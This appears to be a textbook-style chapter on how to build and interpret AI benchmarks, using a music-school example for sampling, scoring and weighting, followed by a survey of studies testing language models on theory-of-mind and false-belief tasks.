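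Bean and colleagues distinguish four ways of choosing items. In *random* sampling, the builder defines the space of possible items and draws from it by chance. In *targeted* sampling, the builder defines the space and deliberately picks items to cover it. In *criterion* sampling, the builder keeps whatever items meet stated rules. In *convenience* sampling, the builder uses items that are easy to get, as with the music test taken from a website. In the review, 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience samples and a further 27.0% used them in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, including 7.0% that used no other method.

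The music school needs a different method for each domain. For tool use, it can sample from a real population, last year's messages to the office. It draws 40 at random and rebuilds each situation in a copy of the booking system. The sample should contain many dull requests to move a lesson by half an hour, because they make up most of the job.

No such archive exists for false beliefs, so the school lists five things that can change (the time, the room, the teacher, the fee and the piece to prepare), four reasons why someone might or might not have heard about a change, and five kinds of people involved. One story for each combination makes 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 stories. In every story, the model must choose between the old arrangement and the new one. The person has heard about the change in half of them, so a model that always answers as if the person hasn't heard gets only half right. This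 targeted sampling supports a claim about stories of this design. It can't show how often the model would misjudge real parents, because their misunderstandings don't come in equal numbers of each kind.

For the music test, the school asks its teachers how they divide their time between topics, writes four-option questions for every topic and draws 60 in those proportions. Statisticians call this a stratified sample. The proportions could be wrong if the teachers misremember how they spend their time, but someone can check their estimates. Old theory papers would be easier to use, but they would be a convenience sample, with many questions on notation because notation is easy to mark.

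The builders of a test suite should keep some items private. Artificial Analysis reports that 60% of the weight in its index now comes from tests with private questions or answers, up from 40% in September and 20% before that. It made this change so that developers would find it harder to tune their models to the test. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes.

### Checking the answers

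If the answer key is wrong on three of the 60 music questions, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that shares the question writer's misconception can score higher. Such errors matter far more near the top of the scale, where a few questions separate the leading models, than when models score 40%.

Even professional testers keep finding errors in the tests they use. In its September update, Artificial Analysis corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer keys of a test of reasoning over long documents. It also found that the grading software for SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had been rejecting code that was correct but slow, so it raised the time limit from 60 seconds to 300. Readers could not have spotted either problem from a table of scores, because a marking error looks the same there as a model's mistake.

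The school gives each question to two teachers who have not seen the answer key. If either disagrees with the key, the writer has to fix the question, accept more than one answer or drop the question. The false-belief stories need this check just as much, because people may reasonably differ about what the mother knows if a story doesn't mention whether she reads her messages. Someone also has to carry out every booking request by hand to make sure the copy of the system allows it.

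Reviewers can find many errors with little work by checking only the items that the best models get wrong. However, these corrections can only raise scores, because the reviewers do not check items on which a model was marked correct for matching a wrong answer in the key. Checking a random sample of the items marked correct as well would give some idea of how many such cases there are.

### Prompts and permitted aids

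A model receives each item inside a prompt, and the rest of the prompt can affect the score about as much as the choice of model. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced each MMLU question with a line naming the subject and added up to five solved examples. The largest GPT-3 model got 43.9% right with the examples and about 37.7% without them. Liang and colleagues report that the same model's score on the same scenario can range from 30% to 80%, depending on the details of the prompt.

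Before HELM, developers mostly chose their own tests and conditions. Liang and colleagues found that the average model had results on only 17.9% of their core scenarios, and that the original papers on a major Google model and a major Anthropic model had no datasets in common. They ran 30 models with the same style of prompt and raised the coverage to 96%.

Using the same prompt for every model is not necessarily fair, because some models respond better to a different wording, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. They still chose plain, generic prompts because they wanted developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language. This is the right choice for a school office that wants a model to answer parents' questions, since parents will not look up the best way to phrase them. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do, perhaps because the ability is dangerous, should try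 many prompts and report the best result. That result measures something different from the score on a generic prompt, and neither should be treated as the model's only score.

Newer models can follow instructions, so Artificial Analysis gives them clear directions instead of solved examples. Output format can still affect scores. In the review, 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, a notation for passing data between programs. A correct answer with a misplaced bracket can be marked wrong. Bean and colleagues advise testing formatting skill separately or allowing a retry.

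Builders must also decide which aids to allow. The Intelligence Index allows none on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions on knowledge and reasoning, but lets models run code on CritPt, a set of physics problems. For AA-Briefcase, in which models work through simulated business projects, it provides thousands of files, a computer without internet access and up to 500 turns. Each of these scores measures the model together with any aids it was given. If the school lets the model search the web during the music questions, it will learn how good the assistant would be, provided that the real assistant can search too, but less about what the model itself knows.

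Composite scores can mix these conditions without it being obvious. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines Epoch AI's own test runs with results from outside sources, which generally do not use the same *scaffold* for every model. A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions, so a difference between two models' scores may partly be a difference between their scaffolds. Without the outside results, there would often be no comparison at all, because nobody can rerun every old model on every test.

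### Scoring the answers

In the review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scores, and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact matching is consistent and costs little to run, and it works for the school's false-belief and music questions because they have fixed options. It doesn't work for open-ended answers, such as a letter to a parent. For these, 17.1% of benchmarks used a language model as a judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

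The 2026 indices have come to rely heavily on language models as judges because their tasks are now so long and open-ended. A judge may favour work by models from its own family. Artificial Analysis therefore divides the judging in AA-Briefcase among three models from different companies, and each check always goes to the same judge. This evens out bias towards any one company, but it wouldn't correct a bias that all three judges share, such as one towards long reports.

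Partial credit can matter even more than the choice of judge. GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A model passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. In September GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. If the criteria were independent and spread evenly across tasks, a model that met 92% of them would get that score, since 0.917^12.75 ≈ 0.33. Related criteria tend to fail together, so the true share is probably lower than 92%, but it could still be far above a third. An accountant who has to sign the result will want the strict figure, but someone who plans to check and correct the model's draft would learn more from the share of criteria it met.

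The school has to make the same choice for its booking requests. If the model moves the lesson but doesn't tell the teacher, two people turn up at different times, so the school gives no credit for a partly completed request.

HELM scored the same answers in several ways. A model from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-best accuracy on a test of questions about stories, at 72.6%. When an answer counted only if the model stayed correct after small changes to the input, such as typing errors, its score fell to 38.9%. Accuracy alone would not have shown this weakness, which matters because real messages often contain typing errors.

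### Comparing with people and with other tests

If the model gets 70% of the music questions right, the school cannot tell whether that is good until it knows how people do on the same questions. In the review, 32.4% of the benchmarks included a human baseline.

How a model compares with humans can depend heavily on which humans are chosen. On MMLU, workers recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site scored 34.5%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the scores of top candidates in the original exams where they could find them and an educated guess where they couldn't. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which was well above the crowd workers but less than half the expert estimate. That estimate combines the scores of specialists in different fields, such as doctors in medicine and lawyers in law, so no single person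 would reach it.

For the school, the relevant people are the staff who now do the work. Its receptionists can answer the false-belief and booking items, and its teachers can answer the music questions, with the same information and aids as the model. If the receptionists get only 85% of the false-belief stories right, the school should recheck the stories before drawing conclusions about them as staff.

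Human baselines also go out of date. In June, Artificial Analysis set the scale of GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, so that human experts had a rating of 1,000. The leading model was already at 1,818. A panel of AI judges compared the work to produce these ratings, so the gap measures the strength of the judges' preference, which may differ from a client's. By the autumn, the company had tied the scale to a model instead, and version 5 of the index dropped the test. Tying the scale to a model keeps ratings stable over time, but readers can no longer see from the scale how a model compares with a person.

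Builders can also check a new test against other evidence. In the review, 35.2% compared their results with those of a similar benchmark and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Some evidence or argument that the test measured what it was said to measure was offered by 53.4%, including fairly light arguments, such as that the tasks come from real programming work. The school could do better than most with little effort by letting the models draft replies to a few hundred new messages, with a receptionist making the final decision, and then checking whether the models with higher scores needed less correction.

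### Combining the scores

The school now tests two models and wants one overall score for each. Model A gets 90% on false belief, 50% on tool use and 60% on music. Model B gets 70% on each.

With equal weights, B wins by 70 to 66.7. If the school counts false belief twice, because misunderstandings cause most of its complaints, A wins by 72.5 to 70. In general, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the three domains in that order, A leads whenever

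w₁ > w₂ + w₃/2

because A is 20 points ahead in the first domain, 20 behind in the second and 10 behind in the third. If the other two domains share the remaining weight equally, A takes the lead once false belief has more than three-sevenths of the total, or about 43%.

A builder who simply counts correct answers over the whole suite still weights the domains, because those with more questions count for more. With 100 stories, 40 booking requests and 60 music questions, A gets 146 out of 200 and B gets 140, so A wins again. Stories get the most weight here because they were easier to produce, so the school wrote more of them. MMLU's published averages also seem to be weighted by number of questions. GPT-3's scores in the four broad subject areas have a plain average of 44.2%, but its reported overall score is 43.9%, which fits such a weighting.

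Adjusting for guessing creates another problem, because it can change which model ranks first. A model that guesses gets 50% on the two-option stories, 25% on the four-option music questions and close to 0% on the booking requests. The usual correction is (score − chance) / (1 − chance), which sets guessing to 0% and a perfect score to 100%. It turns A's results into 80, 50 and 47 and B's into 40, 70 and 60. With equal weights, A now has the higher average. The correction is reasonable, but it doubles every difference on a two-option test, which gives the false-belief stories more influence on the average.

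| Rule for combining | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per domain | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| False belief counted twice | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| Equal weight per item | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Corrected for guessing, equal weight per domain | 58.9 | 56.7 |
| Weakest domain only | 50.0 | 70.0 |

The gaps are also small for a suite of this size. If we treat the items as independent random draws, B's lead of 3.3 points under equal weights has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models item by item might reduce the standard error a little. In the review, only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most readers of published comparisons cannot judge even roughly whether a lead could be due to chance.

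The Intelligence Index publishes all these choices, so readers can work out their effects. CritPt and HLE-Diamond each have 10% of the weight, but the version of CritPt in the index has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000. One CritPt problem therefore moves the index as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. AA-Briefcase has 15% of the weight and produces chess-style ratings rather than percentages. The index converts these to the common scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. In September, GPT-6 Astra was about 85 rating points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the current formula, that lead adds 0.15 × 85/2,000, or about 0.6 of a point, to the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead, the lead would add twice as much, even though the official weight would still be 15%.

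Changing the tests in the index has larger effects. When version 4.0 replaced three older tests in January 2026, The Decoder reported that the top score was 50, compared with 73 under the previous version, although no model had become worse. In October, the move to version 5 widened the best model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, from 3 points to 12. Open-weight models may be weaker on realistic work than the older tests suggested, or their developers may have tuned them to public questions. But a reader who saw only the two numbers could think that the open-weight developers had suddenly fallen behind. For this reason, Sebastian Raschka, who shows the index's scores in an online gallery, records the date of each data pull.

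Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale by fitting a statistical model instead of using hand-picked weights. This works because models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others. The choice of tests still matters, because a scale built mostly from mathematics and code tests will mainly reflect those subjects.

The school may not need a combined score to choose a model. Model A fails half the booking requests, and skill at judging what parents believe won't make up for that. The school could set a minimum score for each domain and compare only the models that pass. A combined score is useful for tracking progress over time or cutting a list of 50 models down to five. It is much less useful for choosing between two models with different strengths, because the result then depends on how the domains are weighted, and only the person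 who needs the model for a particular job can say what those weights should be.

### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues would accept much of this as good practice, but they think the very idea of a *general* suite is a mistake. They compare it to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for tall things, a room just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

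Part of their argument is about how builders chose tasks. If a suite measured general ability, they say, its tasks should follow from a theory of what that ability consists of. GLUE's tasks came from a survey of colleagues. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database made for another purpose, and about 45% of its images came from the United States, compared with roughly 1% each from China and India. Better construction could fix at least some of these problems.

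Raji and colleagues also argue that adding more tasks cannot make a benchmark general. Any dataset is finite, and particular people made it at a particular time for their own reasons, so it cannot represent understanding in general. They think claiming generality also does harm, because a whole field starts aiming for high scores on a limited test, and those scores are then used as advertising. In January 2021 Microsoft called a model's result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, a milestone "toward general AI". Raji and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's objection to averaging across datasets. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat, so an average over both means very little.

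A finite sample can describe a much larger population when it is drawn from a list of that population's members, which is how a poll of 1,000 voters can describe an electorate of millions quite well. There is no such list of everything a model might do, and the range of possible tasks keeps growing, so nobody can sample from it at random or determine what share of it a suite has covered. Liang and colleagues make a similar point when they write that people will not be able to imagine all the tasks until they see technology that brings them to mind. Raji and colleagues are therefore right to object to unlimited claims, and larger suites have not changed that. HELM is much better organised than GLUE and acknowledges what it leaves out, but it took its categories from a conference programme.

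Raji and colleagues recommend building benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. Answering the music school's messages is such a task. A random sample of last year's messages supports a claim about how a model would have handled that year's requests. Next year's requests will probably be similar, unless parents start writing differently once they know that a model is answering. The stories and music questions support narrower claims, because the school designed the stories itself and drew the questions from its own syllabus.

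Composite indices fall somewhere in between. Artificial Analysis describes its index as a primarily text-based suite in English, warns that it may not apply to every use, and publishes enough detail for readers to see what the score covers. The index is informative as a weighted summary of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Interpreting it more broadly, as the name "Intelligence Index" suggests, requires evidence from outside the suite. The school, for instance, would need to know whether models that do well at coding and physics also do well at rearranging piano lessons, which may be true but does not depend on how the index is weighted.

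## Controlled experiments on false-belief reasoning

The music school's stories about missed messages are a version of a test that psychologists have given to children since the 1980s. It is now also one of the most common tests of social reasoning in language models. Researchers have rewritten the stories, added controls, asked adults the same questions and, most recently, examined what happens inside a model as it answers. We can therefore follow a single claim about an ability through several rounds of checking.

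### The two classic tasks

In the *unexpected transfer* task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, something moves while a character is away. In one version, John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box, closes the box and leaves for work. When John comes home and wants to play with the cat, he will look in the basket, because that is where he left it. Many people know the task as the Sally–Anne test, after the characters in a later version.

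In the *unexpected contents* task, from 1987, a container has a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". She reads the label and doesn't look inside. If she phones a friend about it, she will say she has a bag of chocolate.

The test works only if John's belief is false. If Mark had left the cat alone, "the basket" would be the right answer both to where the cat is and to where John will look, and a child could give it without thinking about John. A false belief makes the two answers different, but a child who assumes that people in these stories are always wrong will also pass. Careful testers therefore add *true-belief controls*, which are nearly identical stories in which the character knows the truth. The music school did this by letting half the people in its stories hear about the change.

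### Sixteen answers for one point

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested 11 language models on 40 false-belief tasks, 20 involving unexpected contents and 20 involving unexpected transfers. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones.

Each of Kosinski's tasks consists of eight stories: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and a copy of each of these four with the two objects or places swapped. After each story, the model completes one sentence about the facts (in the popcorn story, what Sam sees when she opens the bag) and one about the belief (what she tells her friend). A model solves the task only if it gets all 16 completions right.

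| Version of the story | Sam's belief | A model that always names the real contents | A model that always repeats the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, bag stays closed | chocolate | wrong | right |
| Sam looks inside first | popcorn | right | wrong |
| Label correct | popcorn | right | right |
| A cousin tells Sam what is inside | popcorn | right | wrong |

A model that completed the factual sentences correctly and always named the real contents in the belief sentences would get 14 of the 16 sentences right without ever attributing a false belief to anyone. A model that also completed the factual sentences correctly but always repeated the label in the belief sentences would get 12 right. Ordinary scoring would give these models 88% and 75%, whereas Kosinski's rule gives both zero.

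The oldest and smallest models solved no tasks. Two models of the GPT-3.5 generation, from November 2022 and March 2023, each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, including 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. These figures are imprecise because there were only 40 tasks, but the gap between the generations is too large to be due to chance.

The controls sharply lowered the older models' scores. In the first version of the study, which had no true-belief controls, the November 2022 model solved 90% of the tasks. Rewriting the stories to meet reviewers' objections cut this to 60%, and adding the controls cut it to 20%. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. The early announcement that theory of mind might have emerged in language models was therefore based largely on a model that failed most of the tasks once the controls were added, although GPT-4 still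 solved most of them.

Kosinski compares GPT-4's result with that of six-year-olds. The children's figures come from a review of 178 earlier studies that used different stories and more lenient scoring, which did not require 16 correct answers to earn a point. The comparison may well understate what GPT-4 could do on these stories, but it is too loose to assign the model a mental age.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the opening sentence, which says only that the bag is full of popcorn, the model almost always predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction moved towards chocolate when the label was mentioned, and settled there once it was clear that Sam had not looked inside. This pattern is difficult to explain as recall of a familiar ending. However, when Sam did look inside the bag, the model still predicted that she would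 report chocolate in 11.5% of 1,000 random completions. The model's answer was still scored as correct, because the official scoring used the lowest temperature.

Another of Kosinski's arguments is less convincing. Scores on the two types of task had a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 models, which he takes as a sign that both depend on one ability, such as detecting false beliefs. But the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and the later ones were better at nearly everything to do with language, so almost any two language tests would probably correlate strongly across them.

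### The same tests for people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to both adults and models. The tests covered false belief, irony, hints, *faux pas* and "strange stories" about such things as lies and double bluffs. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. Including the follow-up experiments, 1,907 people took part.

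On the false-belief test, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and the human participants all scored close to 100%, even on newly written stories. GPT-4 did better than people on the tests of irony, hints and strange stories. The only surprising result was on the faux pas test, where GPT-4 scored well below people, but Llama 2, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored above them.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 usually recognised that Jill would be hurt but replied that the story didn't say whether Lisa knew, which is literally true. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right.

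Llama 2's high score, by contrast, overstated its ability. The expected answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions in which the remark either suggested that the speaker did know or gave no hint either way. People and GPT-4 adjusted their answers, but Llama 2 responded to these two versions in much the same way. The original test had ranked the models wrongly because it had no equivalent of a true-belief control.

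### The transparent bag

The best-known criticism of Kosinski's study is *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, by the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023). Ullman took the two example stories from the study's first version and altered each in four ways that should change the answer for anyone who understands what people can see and know. He then gave the altered stories to the November 2022 model, which had passed the originals.

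In one variation the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. The model still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as the completion of the sentence about her belief. It gave "chocolate" 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, Mark had moved the cat to the box himself, but when Ullman asked where Mark thought it was, the model gave the basket 99%.

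Ullman expected people to object that a few failures shouldn't outweigh many successes, and he answered with an analogy. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 multiplication questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to report a success rate above 99%. The failure suggests the machine has memorised a table of answers, because a real method of multiplying would also work on larger numbers.

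Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two tasks out of 40, and that a few failures can't show how often a model fails or prove that it lacks an ability. He added that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. He compared this to an intelligence test on which poor children missed a question because they had never heard of a regatta.

Ullman and Kosinski both have a point, but they are arguing about different claims. Ullman's eight stories are good evidence against the claim that this model had a general method for working out beliefs, though he doesn't use them to estimate a failure rate. Kosinski's revision supports Ullman here. With its new controls, the same model solved only a fifth of the tasks. In one of those controls, someone tells the character the truth, much as in Ullman's story about the trusted friend. GPT-4 did much better, which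 is a reason not to extend Ullman's conclusion to later models without testing them.

A correction in Ullman's paper also shows how fragile these measurements were. He had tested the transparent bag with a second sentence, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating something. He first reported that the model completed this with "chocolate" as well, but he had typed two spaces instead of one before "Sam finds the bag". The extra space made chocolate the more likely completion, at 53%, whereas with one space popcorn led by 58% to 36%. Even the corrected answers are inconsistent, since in them Sam believes that the bag contains chocolate but is delighted to have found it because she loves popcorn. A single completion was therefore weak evidence of how this model represented Sam.

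Some of the altered stories are less trivial than the title suggests. In one, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him, but the story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. Strachan and colleagues gave variations of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that the models still did significantly worse than the people. The multiplication analogy needs adjusting, because a person who knows how to multiply can also get 213 × 261 wrong. Before we treat a failure as a sign that a model lacks the method, we need to know how often people who have the method make the same mistake.

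### From looking to recognising

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested Kosinski's suggestion about transparency. Their technique, SCALPEL, takes a story that a model gets wrong and spells out one inference at a time. If the model improves when the story states a particular inference, it was probably failing to make that inference by itself.

The experiment used 14 stories in which a woman finds a transparent container with a misleading label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of two foods she loves eating. Each model answered each version of a story 20 times. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time and GPT-3.5 22%. Guessing would have given 50%, so both models favoured the food on the label. The version of GPT-4 tested, from June 2023, had solved 90% of Kosinski's contents tasks.

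| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, so Kosinski's regatta comparison doesn't seem to fit this case. Adding that the character looked at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 did well only when also told that she recognised what was inside.

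Pi and colleagues tested whether this last sentence helps GPT-4 because it practically gives away the answer, or because any extra sentence would move the label further from the question. When the woman recognised what the container "says", accuracy was only 27%, so distance from the label explains little. When she "visualizes" what is inside, it was 56%, so drawing attention to the contents and to her mental state explains more, but not everything. They conclude that GPT-4 was doing something more sophisticated than matching surface patterns, but failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it, which most people infer without noticing.

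GPT-4 could work out what follows from a stated belief, but it had a serious gap in working out what people come to believe from what is in front of them, which daily life constantly requires. Whether this is a failure of theory of mind depends on whether the term includes the second ability.

### Harder stories and newer models

Once models could pass the short stories, researchers started generating difficult ones automatically. ExploreToM, a 2025 project by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, builds stories by varying who enters, leaves, talks to whom and moves what, and searches for combinations that a model gets wrong. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) report in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that on these adversarial stories OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B never was. Because the search selects for failure,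 these figures don't indicate how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

GPT-4o answered without a long chain of reasoning. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, do better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model with reasoning switched on and off. All got full marks on simple Sally–Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on stories about what one character thinks another believes.

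For the perturbations, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles, since the newer models could have been trained on his published ones. They report results for two questions on each of seven variations, with half marks for answers that came close. Averaging their scores gives the following.

| Model | Five variations (10 questions) | Transparent containers, and "on" instead of "in" (4 questions) |
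|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% |

On most of the variations, these models did far better than the one Ullman tested. The most useful comparison is between the two Claude rows, which differ only in reasoning. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes, but it corrected itself when the testers asked why. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the model already had the ability and that reasoning makes the model more likely to use it.

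The models failed almost completely in the right-hand column. In the "on" story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Adu then enters the room, where the flower is in plain view, but the models answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that seeing why this is wrong requires picturing the scene, which comes easily to people but not to language models.

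The wording of the story may also explain the failure. Ullman's version included a sentence in which John looks around the room. The new version omits it, though it does say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably take the question to be about the moment Adu walks in, in which case "on the chest" is a good answer. GPT-5 also lost a full mark on a question with no obvious answer, about which way a driver will turn at a road sign he can't read. De Haan and colleagues report no human answers to the new stories, so it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to the items.

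There is better evidence of bias in slightly older reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another group's results on a reworded set of Sally–Anne stories. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions. o3-mini, on its highest reasoning setting, scored 99.5% and 28.5%. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern, with 38.5% and 80.5%. The reasoning models seem to have overlearned the idea that characters in such stories are mistaken, and their false-belief scores alone would have hidden this problem. In most of Ullman's variations the character knows better, so the newer models' success on them suggests that the bias has weakened. However, Claude's reasoning on the flower story still includes the phrase "classic false belief task".

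Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, report much less favourable results, mainly because they tested a different kind of model. They ran 41 open-weight models with up to about 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They wanted to know how much of human performance a system could learn from the statistics of language alone, so they needed models with known sizes and training rather than the strongest ones.

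In one of their stories, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. In the control version, David sees her do it. The story ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the testers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible next words:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

The log odds should be positive when David missed the move and negative when he saw it. Trott and colleagues used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. They varied which place the story mentions first and last, and whether it ends with what David thinks or with where he looks. They counted a model as sensitive to what David knows if his presence or absence reliably shifted its log odds. A model can meet this criterion and still answer wrongly most of the time if it generally has a strong preference for one of the places.

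Only 14 of the 41 models were sensitive. The best models were right on 74.5% of the stories and the average model on 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Seven larger models, mostly with around 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive, although their accuracy was only 58% to 73%. None of these models could reason in writing before answering, because the testers measured the probability of the next word. The results therefore don't conflict with GPT-5's full marks on simple stories, but they show that a claim about "language models" in general would be wrong. Results from the leading models are a poor guide for someone who plans to run a small model on a school's own computer.

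The same experiment found a smaller effect in both people and models. They were more likely to attribute a false belief when the story ended with "thinks" than when it ended with "looks for". People often say "he thinks" when they doubt that he is right, so a model could learn this from word patterns. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the models' range. However, whether David saw the move affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models, which suggests that people use more than the word patterns these models had learned.

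### How much of the difficulty is keeping track of events?

A model that answers a false-belief question wrongly may have misread the story, lost track of an object or reasoned badly about what a character knows. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities with a system called PDDL-MIND. A language model first translates the story into a formal planning language with seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. An ordinary program then carries out the actions, skipping any that are impossible at that point, and produces a checked record of the situation after each step. Finally, the language model uses this record to answer the question.

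One of their tests was MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about people moving around a home. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 88.3% with the checked record, compared with 82.5% for people. Translating the story without having the program check it gave 77.4%, so more than half of the gain came from describing the events more clearly and the rest from tracking them correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 69.4% to 90.9%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on complex theory-of-mind tests mostly because they read and keep records unreliably, rather than because they reason poorly about beliefs.

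Nearly all of the improvement came on questions about *goals*, such as what someone who keeps opening cupboards is looking for, where GPT-4o rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. On questions about beliefs, GPT-4o rose only from 85.3% to 91.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 93.3% to 92.7%. Both models therefore had little difficulty with beliefs on this test to begin with, and the overall score of 61.4% would have misled a reader who took it for a measure of false-belief reasoning.

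The record lists where things are, and also which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard. Working out who saw what is a large part of understanding a false-belief story, so the program does some of the reasoning about minds as well as the bookkeeping. Yi and colleagues could fairly reply that, in these stories, who saw what follows mechanically from where people were. That is true, but it may be evidence of how simple the stories are as much as of why the models make mistakes.

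Some errors remained even with the record. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of GPT-4o's errors, 20 from MMToM-QA and 20 from a test with several characters, and attributed 27 of them to bad reasoning from a correct record. In one example, Karen opens a fridge and then a microwave containing chips, but leaves the chips there. The model concluded that she had been looking for chips. Misjudging what she wanted from what she did is closer to what most people mean by a failure of theory of mind than losing track of what is in a cupboard.

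### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin and colleagues looked for the mechanism directly, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model. They concentrated on its 1,920 *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the point where the model chooses its next word.

They compared three kinds of problem with the same structure:

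- A character sees where something is and then either misses or sees it move. Where does she think it is?
- A photograph shows where something was before it moved. What does the photograph show?
- A Python program makes a list called b from a list called a, and then changes a. If the program used "b = a.copy()", b keeps the old values. If it used "b = a", b changes too.

In each case, the model has to determine whether a representation still matches the current state of things. Psychologists have long used false photographs as a comparison for false beliefs because a photograph, like a list, has no mind.

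Sahin and colleagues tested each head by running the model on two nearly identical prompts, such as one in which the character misses the move and one in which she sees it. They copied one head's output from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two answers. Repeating this for every head gave a profile of which heads matter for detecting a mismatch. The profiles for the three kinds of problem were very similar, with correlations of 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

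Similar profiles could come from different processes, so they also tested whether the signal transferred between tasks. They measured how the heads' activity differed between matching and mismatching photographs, and added that difference while the model read a story about beliefs. This pushed its answer towards the alternative location slightly more than the difference measured on belief stories did. The signal from Python code also worked, at about three-quarters of the strength. Transfer in other directions was weaker. For example, on photograph problems the code signal had only 23% of the effect of the photograph signal.

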